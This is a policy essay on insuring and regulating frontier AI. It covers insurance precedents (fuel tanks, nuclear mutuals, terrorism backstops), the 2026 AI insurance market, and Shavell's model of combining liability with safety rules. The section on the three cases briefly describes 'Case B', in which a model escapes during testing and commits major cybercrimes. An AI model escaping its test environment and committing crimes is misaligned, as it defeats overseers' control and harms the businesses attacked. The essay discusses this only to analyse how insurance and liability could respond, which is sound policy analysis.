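Insurers have less to correct when a product harms its buyers, because buyers can switch to a competitor. Insurers' best opportunity to reduce losses is in large, rare accidents that injure people who didn't buy the product.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance. Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC did not pay for it, but the conclusions favour the company's line of business.

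### Fuel tanks, oil wells and cyberattacks

Some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from petrol stations. American law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay to clean up a leak. Many states set up public funds that charged everyone a flat fee, so the owner of an old tank paid no more than the owner of a new one. Michigan's fund ran out of money in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks.

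In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White used 14 years of data on tank leaks to estimate the effect of switching to private insurance. The switch reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20%. Over eight years it prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state, saving over $400 million, mainly because owners closed or replaced bad tanks before they leaked.

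This is good evidence that risk-based premiums work better than flat ones, but the study didn't compare insurance with no insurance. Fuel tanks are also among the easiest hazards to insure, because there are thousands of them, they leak often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, and an inspector can find out how old they are.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) bears more directly on whether to make cover compulsory. Small oil and gas companies in Texas could abandon a well, go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up. Texas then required operators to post a bond, from $25,000 for the smallest to $250,000 for the largest, which most would obtain by paying a premium to a private insurer. Boomhower found that small companies' environmental performance improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with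 better records. A bond creates less moral hazard than ordinary insurance, because the insurer can try to recover what it pays out from the operator. The requirement worked partly by driving out firms that couldn't afford the risks they were taking, so a similar rule for AI would probably also favour the largest developers.

Cyber insurance is a more discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. Cyber insurers long relied on annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. Some also made it harder to learn from attacks. For an earlier study, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators.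 They found that lawyers who manage the response to a breach often restrict what investigators write down, so that people harmed by the breach can't use it in court. This makes the company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but also less likely to learn how to prevent another attack.

Trout agrees that this happens, and would counter it with disclosure laws and with liability that doesn't depend on proving negligence. Trout also thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require precautions such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Cyber insurance has become profitable too, but this is weak evidence that customers are safer. According to Semafor, insurers that had lost heavily on cyber risks in the 2010s started using better data, but they also raised premiums and narrowed their cover, which could have restored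 profits on its own.

A better argument is that even an insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one can charge more for running more AI systems, which gives both developers a reason to run fewer. This resembles Shavell's argument about liability for unforeseen harm, and it has the same drawback of discouraging useful activity along with dangerous activity.

Trout's historical examples are harder to assess. After American states made employers responsible for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But machinery, unions and labour law also changed over that period, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much insurers contributed.

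### Nuclear power: shared losses and peer inspection

The closest precedent for insuring a few companies against a rare catastrophe is American nuclear power. Insurers and electricity companies told Congress in the 1950s that they would not go ahead without government support, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided it. The arrangement now has two layers:

1. Operators must buy as much private insurance as is available, now about $500 million per site, from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers.
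2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors.

Together the layers provide about $16 billion, and the operators' liability stops there. If the damage were greater, Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. The cap thus makes the industry partly judgment-proof by law. Operators also pay the same amount into the second layer whether their reactors are run well or badly.

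The second layer, the shared liability that Congress added in 1975, gives each company a reason to care how the others run their plants. Reddy's essay on insurance and AI liability partly credits it with the creation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which operators inspect one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* points out that the operators founded INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Fear after the accident seems to have mattered more than the prospect of having to pay.

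After the accident the operators also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns. NEIL insures only members of INPO, and INPO's inspections affect its premiums. Inspectors grade each plant and rely mainly on embarrassment in front of other operators. In one case where that failed, INPO forced out two of a company's senior executives by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

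Serious safety incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But federal regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and the threat of losing a licence reinforced INPO's peer pressure. American Nuclear Insurers already covered the industry before the accident and didn't prevent it. NEIL's members also risked losing their own reactors, whereas an AI catastrophe might not destroy any of the developer's property.

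In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. Trout says the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude. Their success is encouraging for Case A, but it is little evidence about Case C because engineers had already described the kind of accident the insurers were assessing.

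### The market in 2026

Most policies written before about 2024 don't mention AI. Insurers call the AI losses that such policies might cover "silent" exposure, because nobody decided whether to include them. Many insurers are now removing the ambiguity by excluding AI. Standard clauses that American insurers can use to exclude losses from generative AI took effect on January 1, 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers' withdrawal could hold back the use of AI, and proposes four policy measures to strengthen the AI insurance market.

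A small specialist market is growing. Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018. The startup Armilla offers up to $25 million of AI liability cover, and AIUC offers up to $50 million to companies that pass an audit against its own standard. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the public positions they found, 53% covered the threat, 20% excluded it and the rest were ambiguous. These figures come largely from marketing material, so they probably overstate how much insurers would pay.

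The available cover also doesn't match the incidents that occur. A companion study of 3,054 AI incidents found seven insurance products that covered gradual decline in a model's accuracy, which had caused no recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers seem to prefer risks they can measure, which makes business sense but leaves gaps in cover.

Frontier developers need far more than $50 million in insurance. OpenAI has bought some cover for emerging AI risks, and although the reported figures conflict, Semafor puts the total at no more than $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that losses from a catastrophic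 incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and discloses that it has promised to cover certain losses of other parties without limit.

Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to EconoFact. Google and Microsoft already use captive insurers, subsidiaries that insure their owners. A captive can help a company budget for losses, but it brings in no outside money and can hardly refuse to cover its parent. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the leading laboratories are poor customers for any insurer because they are large enough to do without one and know far more about their own risks than an underwriter does. This knowledge gap is a serious problem for regulation by insurance, because an insurer can't sensibly reward a precaution without being able to tell whether it works. The access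 that METR now has at Anthropic would be at least as valuable to an underwriter as it is to METR.

### Two kinds of mandate, and a mutual

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that the obvious way to make AI developers buy insurance, a broad, shallow mandate, would be a mistake. Such a mandate would require many companies to insure against ordinary harms, up to modest limits, and let them use captives (insurers they own). Insurers already sell much of this cover, and customers already punish companies for unreliable products, so the mandate would create paperwork without affecting the largest risks.

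Trout's alternative would apply to a few major developers, cover only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and bar captive insurers that cover only their owner. Trout hopes this would lead to a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual. An insurer that covered every leading developer could fund safety research without rival insurers benefiting from it, and a careless developer couldn't switch to a more lenient insurer.

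If a single insurer overlooked a danger, its safety requirements would not cover that danger at any developer. It would also have to set a price with little evidence. Charging too little would give developers cheap cover for dangerous work, while charging too much could stop useful work, since developers could not buy cover elsewhere.

A mutual could also start without a mandate. In September 2026 Trout and two colleagues at AIUC, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, proposed one in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Developers would put their own money at risk, and the mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. The three object that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Peer review would provide that investigation if members were willing to show their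 mistakes to competitors.

Trout described in January how such a mutual might work. It would be a nonprofit that set each member's premium according to its risk and level of activity, and no member would control the board. Federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, but the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival developer. If developers refused to form one, the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it jointly, probably at a higher price.

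Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another way to encourage mutuals, which is to make developers share any catastrophe losses that the responsible company can't pay. This would give them a financial reason to monitor one another. The nuclear industry's four years of inaction after 1975 suggest that charging companies only after a disaster may not be enough, so premiums paid in advance seem better.

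A mutual insurer with five or six developers as members would not spread losses very far. If five equal members faced a $20 billion claim, each would ultimately pay about $4 billion. The case for a mutual therefore depends mainly on whether its members would supervise one another well. Nuclear operators were mostly local monopolies that had little to fear from helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. They might agree on standards that suited them all, or use safety rules against a smaller rival. INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, also had the backing of a regulator that could close plants, and no American regulator has comparable power over frontier AI.

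### When private money runs out

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for losses that a mutual could not cover. Investors who buy such a bond receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The trigger for a hurricane bond can be wind speed. Leung and colleagues find that nobody has settled on a trigger for AI, because an outage or the withdrawal of a model may have little to do with how much damage people suffered.

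| Arrangement | Who carries a very large loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Captive insurer | The developer | No outside money or independent scrutiny |
| Mutual insurer | All its members | Few members, who compete with one another |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | No agreed trigger for payment |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, unless the government recovers the money from industry | Moral hazard if the support is cheap |

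The case for a government backstop is that the state will probably end up paying anyway. No government could credibly promise to ignore the victims of a major disaster, so a developer that pays nothing for this protection receives a hidden subsidy. A backstop can also keep private insurers in the market. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover. In response, Congress created a programme in 2002 in which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers.

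That programme expires in 2027, and the Washington think tank FDD (2025) wants Congress to use the renewal to add a similar scheme for cyberattacks. It argues that the scheme would lower premiums at almost no cost to taxpayers if the government recovered its payments from the industry afterwards. In a comment to the Treasury, FDD (2026) added that attacks can affect thousands of organisations that share infrastructure, and that the market is unlikely to solve this problem quickly enough by itself.

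The terrorism programme charges nothing in advance, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* cites evidence that the programme has made insurers less careful than those in comparable countries. A backstop for AI would need to charge developers according to the danger they create, for example through the fee on training runs that Trout proposed in 2024. Governments are bad at setting such prices, as the troubled finances of American flood insurance show, but a rough charge would be better than free protection.

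The terrorism programme may be more useful as a source of information. Both Trout and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggest adapting it to make insurers estimate what they would owe in scenarios such as an AI-triggered financial collapse. The exercise would cost little, and insurers might find exposures they had missed.

### The three cases

In Case A, insurance works mainly through the victim's policy. If a criminal steals a business's customer records, the business can claim on its cyber policy, so its insurer has a good reason to insist on better security beforehand. The developer's insurer pays only if the developer is liable, which is difficult to prove, so it has little reason to demand safeguards against misuse. If one model helped criminals attack thousands of businesses at once, the attacks would no longer be independent, and cyber insurers might respond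 with new exclusions.

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* came close to predicting Case B. Months before the break-ins, it gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. A typical policy may not have paid, though. General liability cover is mainly for injuries and physical damage. Professional cover is mainly for mistakes in products or services, and these models were not serving a customer. The known damage may also have been smaller than a large company's deductible. An insurer would have been more useful beforehand, if it had required developers to check that testing partners' simulations were cut off from the internet. It would have had to foresee that risk, but a mutual could have passed the lesson from one developer to the others as soon as the first incident came to light, without waiting for a public announcement.

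In Case C, payment depends on how the insurer drafted the policy. Some policies cover only the events they list, which can't include a harm nobody has named. Others cover a general type of loss, such as liability for bodily injury, unless an exclusion applies. These policies may pay for a Case C harm because nobody thought to exclude it, just as old liability policies paid for asbestos claims. If the wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

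The new exclusions are reducing this accidental protection. An insurer can exclude everything "arising out of" AI without foreseeing the specific harm. Specialist policies restore some of the cover with broad terms such as "AI model error", but their limits are tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Liability cover also pays only when the policyholder is liable, and most claims in Case C would fail because the harm was not foreseeable.

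An insurer can't require a precaution against a harm it hasn't thought of, and scenario exercises help only if somebody thinks of the right scenario. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, but Trout notes that this requirement also covers only reasonably foreseeable risks. Insurers can still charge more when they are unsure, as experienced ones tend to, which makes it expensive to deploy a system that nobody understands well.

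A legislature that adopted Trout's narrow mandate could help by defining a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage. If it borrowed SB 53's list of dangers instead, developers could comply fully and still have no cover for Case C.

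## The economic case for using rules and liability together

An advance rule may add only paperwork if the threat of lawsuits already makes companies careful, and adding liability to a good rule may bring only legal fees. Economists used to treat the two as alternatives and recommend whichever was cheaper to run. Steven Shavell was among the first to argue formally for using both. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that matter: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, how likely their victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. He expressed the first three mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

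### The model

Many companies carry on a risky activity. Each spends an amount x on care, and its chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. An accident does harm h. Companies differ in how much harm they could do, and each knows its own figure. The cost to society of one company's activity is its spending on care plus the harm to be expected:

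x + p(x)h

The total cost of care and expected harm is lowest when the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Companies that could do more harm should therefore spend more on care.

Liability doesn't quite produce this result, because some victims never sue and some companies can't pay. Let q be the chance that the victim sues and y the company's assets. The company then minimises

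x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. This is the same problem as society's, with a smaller number in place of h. A company that could do $100,000 of harm, has $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit takes as much care as if it could do only $72,000 of harm. Shavell assumes strict liability, but he finds that negligence would give broadly similar results.

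A regulator could instead order every company to spend at least s on care. In the model, the regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but not how much harm each company could do, so s has to be the same for everyone. The best s is the amount that would suit a company of average harmfulness. Companies that could do little harm then spend too much, and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

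When the rule and liability apply together, each company must obey the rule and also pay for any harm it causes. Its care is the larger of s and the level liability would induce. This lets the regulator relax the rule. Without liability, relaxing the rule would make every company less careful, but with it, the companies that could do the most harm may still take more care than the rule requires. The rule then mainly affects companies that could do less harm, which need less care.

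Shavell proves that the best arrangement depends on how far q and y weaken the incentive to take care:

- Liability alone is best if victims always sue and every company can pay in full.
- A rule alone is enough if lawsuits are so rare, or assets so small, that liability can't make up for a more relaxed rule.
- Between these extremes it is best to use both, with a lower rule than the regulator would choose without liability.

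If a government could use only one of them, the rule would be better when liability is weak or when companies are much alike.

### Shavell's example

In Shavell's numerical example, a company's potential harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The chance of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so another $10 of care cuts it by about 63%. The last dollar of care prevents a dollar of expected harm when 0.1h × e^(−0.1x) = 1, which gives

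x = 10 ln(0.1h)

The least dangerous company should spend $69.08 and the most dangerous $92.10. The average harm is $55,000, so a rule used alone should require $86.12. The formula gives what a company spends under liability when h is replaced with q × min(h, y).

The table gives Shavell's rules for three combinations of assets and lawsuits, and the average costs (care plus expected harm) calculated from his formulas. The average cost per company is $96.13 under the rule alone in all three cases, and would be $94.62 with perfectly chosen care.

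| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Most that liability makes any company spend | Average cost with liability alone | Best rule alongside liability | Average cost with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $88.82 | $94.73 | $70 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $84.23 | $96.17 | $76 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $80.06 | $99.44 | $86.12 | $96.13 |

When companies have $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the $70 rule affects only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. When companies have $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time, the $76 rule affects those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm. When companies have $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time, the rule stays at $86.12, every company spends exactly that amount, and liability adds nothing.

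Shavell says that liability alone also does better than the rule alone in the $70,000 case. His formulas put the rule alone ahead by about four cents, but this doesn't affect his argument for using both.

More importantly, the gains from joint use are tiny here. Adding the rule to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per company when companies have assets of $80,000, and 13 cents when they have $70,000. Shavell's model leaves out the cost of running each system, though he discusses it at the end. Only about three companies in 10,000 have accidents, so a liability system that costs $200 per accident costs about six cents per company. But somebody has to check compliance with a rule whether or not there is an accident. If this cost 20 cents per company, the rule would be worth adding only when companies have assets of $60,000, where it saves more than $3. The proof that joint use is best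 therefore doesn't show that its savings exceed the cost of running both systems, and nobody has the figures needed to repeat the calculation for frontier AI.

Shavell tentatively suggests that actual law follows the model's logic. Someone felling a tree in their garden knows more about it than any official could, can probably pay for the neighbour's garage, and is easy to identify, so the law relies mainly on liability. Legislators add rules for dams and factories because a collapsing dam can do more damage than its owner could pay for, and a cancer can be hard to trace to a particular factory. Frontier AI can also do more damage than its developer could pay for, and the harm is often hard to trace to its source.

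Laws such as California's SB 53 differ from the rule in Shavell's model because they don't set a common minimum standard of care. Each developer writes its own safety framework, which avoids forcing the same precautions on very different companies. But this gives up the main advantage of a common standard, which works even when a company's own incentives are weak. A company with little to fear from lawsuits has little reason to write itself a demanding framework. Laws of this kind therefore need support from liability more than ordinary safety standards do.

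Shavell also assumes that companies obey the rule and that the regulator chooses it well. But *The complementary roles of liability, regulation and insurance* points out that rules go out of date, need strong enforcement and may reflect lobbying. These are further reasons to keep liability even where rules are the main way to control risk.

### Adding audits and insurance

Shavell's example contains no auditors or insurers, but it can easily be extended to include them. Audits and disclosure can raise q, because a victim who learns which model caused the harm knows whom to sue. Compulsory insurance can raise y, because it adds the insurer's money to the company's. The next table starts from the case where liability was useless and changes one number at a time.

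| Change | Assets or cover | Chance of a lawsuit | Best rule | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | $96.13 |
| Better audits | $60,000 | 90% | $70 | $95.10 |
| Compulsory cover | $100,000 | 50% | $86.12 | $96.13 |
| Both | $100,000 | 90% | $70 | $94.67 |

In this example, insurance alone achieves nothing, because a company that expects to escape half of all lawsuits takes too little care even if it can pay every claim in full. Audits alone help if they cost less than about a dollar per company. With both insurance and audits, liability is strong enough that any company whose potential harm exceeds about $61,000 would spend more than $86.12 on care, even if the rule still required only that amount. The harms are invented, so the amounts mean little for AI, but the order of the two reforms may matter. If victims can't find out who harmed them, a legislature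 should probably fix that before it requires developers to buy insurance.

An audit raises q only if its findings reach people who might sue. California's confidential incident reports, for example, may help officials much more than victims. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan 2026) shows more generally that what liability can achieve depends on the record available to the court. Regulation can improve that record, but developers can also design their products to leave a record that favors them. A medical AI system might log its warnings to doctors more carefully than its mistakes.

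Insurance has to be compulsory because those who most need it have the least reason to buy it. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) considers someone with $30,000 who could buy $100,000 of cover. Declining the policy is rational because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for liability that this person would not bear without insurance.

Once a company has to buy liability insurance, its incentive to take care depends on how the premium is set. If the insurer can see how careful the company is and charges accordingly, the company pays for its expected harm in advance and behaves as though it had enough assets to cover that harm. If the insurer can't see this, care no longer lowers what the company pays, which creates moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe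 it and to weaken care when they can't.

The second outcome is especially dangerous if the regulator has already relaxed the rule. Suppose companies have $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, so the regulator sensibly sets the rule at $70. The legislature then requires every company to buy full cover from insurers who can't observe care. Every company cuts its spending on care to $70, and the average cost rises from $94.73 to $120.15, which is far worse than using either tool alone in any of Shavell's three cases. The regulator would have to put the rule back to $86.12. Since the evidence on whether insurers really reward care is mixed, it would be unwise to relax AI safety rules merely because developers are insured.

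However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* cites an argument by the economist Beard that small assets can encourage spending on care. A company that expects an accident to bankrupt it loses nothing by spending some of its money on care beforehand, since that money would otherwise go to the victims. In theory, such a company could even spend too much on care.

### When the regulator knows more

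In Shavell's basic model, companies know everything about their own risks. He then considers a version in which the regulator knows something they don't. Harm in this version has two parts. The first, which the company knows, is anywhere from $0 to $90,000. The second, which only the regulator knows, is the same for every company and is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Each company has $80,000, and victims sue 90% of the time.

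| Common part of the harm | Best rule used alone | Best rule alongside liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | None |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

Companies have to act on the average they expect, $10,000. If the true figure is $0, they are already too careful, and a rule would only add to the waste. If it is $20,000, they are not careful enough, so the regulator raises the rule to $81. A rule used alone barely changes, because it has to cover every kind of danger at once. With liability in place, the regulator can aim the rule at what the companies have misjudged.

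Shavell argues that a regulator can't always simply tell firms what it knows, because some information is too technical to pass on easily. With frontier AI, confidentiality may be another obstacle. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential incident reports from several developers, so it could notice a problem common to all their models before any one developer does. It might not be free to publish the details, but legislators could use that knowledge in deciding what to require. The office would need staff able to see the pattern, and the legislature would have to act on it.

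### Guessing what a court will require

Negligence liability creates a different problem, because a company doesn't know how much care a court will later consider enough. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) show in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that this uncertainty can make companies either too careless or too careful.

Suppose a company is taking the right amount of care. Expected harm is $100,000, and spending another $1,000 on care would reduce it by $1,000. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find it negligent after an accident, so the reduction in harm saves it only $500. But the extra care also makes a finding of negligence less likely. If courts are fairly predictable, the $1,000 might lower that chance by one percentage point, which is worth another $1,000 to the company. It gains $1,500 by spending $1,000, so it takes too much care.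 If the court's standard is very hard to predict, the same $1,000 might lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, which is worth $100. The company then gains only $600, so it takes too little care.

Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of an area where the standard is predictable, and genetic engineering as one where it is not. In this respect, frontier AI today looks much like genetic engineering did in 1987.

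They then add a safety rule and assume that no court will accept less care than it requires, so the rule raises a company's estimate of what a court will demand. This makes companies more careful, which is useful if they were too careless and harmful if they were already too careful. As in Shavell's model, the best rule requires less than the ideal amount of care, because uncertainty about the court leads companies to do more than the rule requires.

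Much depends on that assumption about courts, because compliance defences can lead companies to expect that following the rules will protect them from lawsuits. They could then treat a low regulatory standard as a target instead of a minimum.

### Unequal wealth and other reasons to combine them

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, thinks neither argument is adequate. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, a regulator could order the ideal amount of care, so it is unclear why liability is needed. Shavell's result depends on courts repeating the same mistake indefinitely. If only half of victims sue, for example, courts could double the damages, and companies would again expect to pay for the harm they do, up to the limit of their assets.

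Schmitz proves that if courts make this correction and all companies are equally rich, using both tools never has any benefit. In Shavell's $80,000 case, courts would raise damages by a ninth. Every company that could do up to $72,000 of harm would then take the right amount of care, and more dangerous companies would all spend $88.82. A rule below $88.82 would only force some of the safer companies to spend too much. If the rule were higher, it would determine how much every company spends, and liability would have no effect.

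The correction is easy when nine victims in ten sue, but if only one in twenty does, damages have to be twenty times the harm, which the US Supreme Court's guidance on punitive damages would probably rule out. Shavell's assumption is therefore more reasonable for AI harms that are hard to trace than Schmitz's criticism implies. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua find that making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve safety. They also find that liability cannot deal fully efficiently with extreme risks, and conclude that regulation can do better for those.

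Schmitz does accept using both rules and liability when some companies are much richer than others. A rule controls the poor companies, which have little to lose in court, while liability makes the rich ones take as much care as the harm they could do warrants. If enough companies are poor, using both is better than using either alone, and the best rule is again less strict than it would be without liability. In theory, applying the rule only to poor companies would be better still, though Schmitz notes that this might be unacceptable because it treats companies unequally.

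American states have done nearly the reverse, since their frontier AI laws require the least of small developers, which lawsuits also deter least. This is defensible, because Schmitz assumes that a company's wealth is unrelated to how much harm it can cause, whereas the richest AI companies generally build the most capable models. Even they couldn't pay for a large enough catastrophe, so every developer is poor in that sense. But Schmitz's analysis still suggests that exempting a small company with a dangerous AI model is a mistake.

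Irreversible harm is another reason to use both rules and liability. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, study risks such as death and serious injury, where compensation is only partial and victims can change how much they expose themselves to danger. In their model, negligence liability alone is inefficient, but a safety rule may make it work better by allowing courts to demand a higher, more efficient standard of care. The standard set by the rule should still be lower than the one courts apply.

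*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that lawsuits can discourage useful activity, because innovators don't capture all the benefits they create and courts sometimes punish safe companies by mistake. A regulator who says in advance which companies are safe can reduce their fear of being wrongly punished, even though the regulator also makes mistakes.

### What if nobody knows?

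These arguments for joint use all rely on rules and liability failing for different reasons. Rules may fail because the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, and liability may fail because a company escapes a lawsuit or lacks the money to pay. Combining them is much less useful when the regulator and the company lack the same information.

Suppose every accident in Shavell's example also did $1 million of damage that nobody had imagined. The regulator would still set the rule at $86.12, although about $116 would now be right. Liability wouldn't make companies take any more care either. Better audits of the usual kind and full insurance would raise q and y, but a company still couldn't account for a harm it doesn't know exists.

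Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine a milder form of shared ignorance, in which the developer and the regulator both know that an AI system might harm the public but not how much. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, but the regulator can't observe by how much, so it can't set a tax that would correct each developer's behaviour. In their model, if the uncertainty is large, the best policy is for the regulator to limit the system to a certain number of users first, then use the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example.

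This policy reaches the best possible outcome without liability. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing or regulatory approval was not enough, and that testing with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. Whether liability is needed seems to depend on the details of the model. Both versions are more relevant to Case A than to Case C, because everyone knows there is something to measure. A limited trial would also miss a harm that appears only at full scale.

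*Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) goes further by allowing for dangers that no one has thought of. People may be unaware of an activity, of a type of harm, or of a link between an activity and a harm they already know. Case B involved a new link, and Case C involves a new type of harm.

In this model, the efficient level of care against an unknown danger is zero, given what people believe at the time. Then the first accident happens and the victim sues. Under strict liability, the court orders the injurer to pay, and others learn that the activity is dangerous but not how dangerous. Under negligence, the court must also say how much care would have been reasonable, and others can infer the size of the risk from that standard. In the simplest version, a level of care x costs x², a harm of size 1 has probability d, and care reduces the expected harm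 to d(1 − x). The efficient level of care is then d/2, so if the court sets a standard of 0.2, everyone can infer that the probability is 40%.

Chakravarty and colleagues regard this as an important advantage of negligence, and it holds even if the court does not make the first injurer pay. In Case C, the claim would probably fail for lack of foreseeability, but a judge could still explain what developers should do from now on.

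The advantage is smaller in practice. The economic model assumes that the lawsuit reveals the probability of harm, but a single incident with a frontier AI system is weak evidence of how often it will recur. Most lawsuits also settle before a judge announces any standard. In the economic model, learning starts only after somebody has been harmed. An incident report or a published audit could make information public sooner, and could also cover near misses that nobody sues over.

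## Responsive and smart regulation: choosing, ordering and mixing tools

In the economic models, a regulator applies one rule to every company, regardless of behavior. In practice, inspectors can go easy on a company that cooperates and get tougher with one that doesn't. Two theories from the 1990s address how to do this well. Responsive regulation deals with when to persuade and when to punish, and smart regulation adds insurers, auditors and other outsiders who can put pressure on a company. Both theories grew out of work on polluters, coal mines and nursing homes, so whether their advice suits frontier AI is a separate question.

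### Tit for tat

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) borrow an example from John Scholz, who studied enforcement as a repeated game. A regulator wants a factory to emit less sulphur. The factory can cooperate by looking for the cleanest way to operate, or it can evade the rules. The regulator can be flexible and overlook technical breaches while the factory makes real progress, or it can be strict and insist on every requirement, including equipment that a cleaner process has made unnecessary. The table shows what the factory pays each year and how much sulphur is kept out of the air.

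| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Factory cooperates | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Factory evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

If the factory and the regulator deal with each other only once, the factory will evade and the regulator will be strict, because each gains by doing so whatever the other does: evading saves the factory $1 million, and strictness removes another 25 tons. The factory then pays $3 million and 75 tons are removed, whereas cooperation would have cost it $2 million and removed 100 tons.

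Repeated dealings change this if the regulator plays tit for tat, starting out flexible and then matching the factory's last move. Suppose the factory cheats for one year and saves $1 million. The regulator is strict the next year, so a factory that goes back to cooperating pays $4 million instead of $2 million, for a net loss of $1 million. If it keeps evading, it pays $3 million instead of $2 million each year the standoff lasts. On these figures, cheating pays only if the chance of another round is below 50%. The regulator also has to forgive, because a factory that expected strict treatment forever would have no reason to stop evading.

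Ayres and Braithwaite base the same advice on a less cynical view of business. In his research on nursing homes, Braithwaite found that managers often agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Many managers cared about their residents and resented being treated as crooks, while others cared mainly about money. The same manager could switch between these motives within a month. An inspector rarely knows beforehand which motive will guide a manager, so it makes sense to try persuasion first and punish only if it fails.

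### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator needs more than one punishment to do this. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there.

They argue that the severe sanction at the top allows most cases to end at the bottom. If a fine is the worst that can happen, a company may find it cheaper to pay, or to spend years negotiating. If each refusal leads to something worse, delay stops being attractive. The threat also helps people inside the company who want to obey the law. One nursing home administrator told Braithwaite that without inspectors, the staff would have had no power over the owner.

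The threat must also be believable. Some regulators can close a television station but can't impose any milder penalty. No politician would accept closing a station over a minor offence, so the station can safely ignore the regulator. A regulator with several intermediate sanctions can usually find one that fits the offence.

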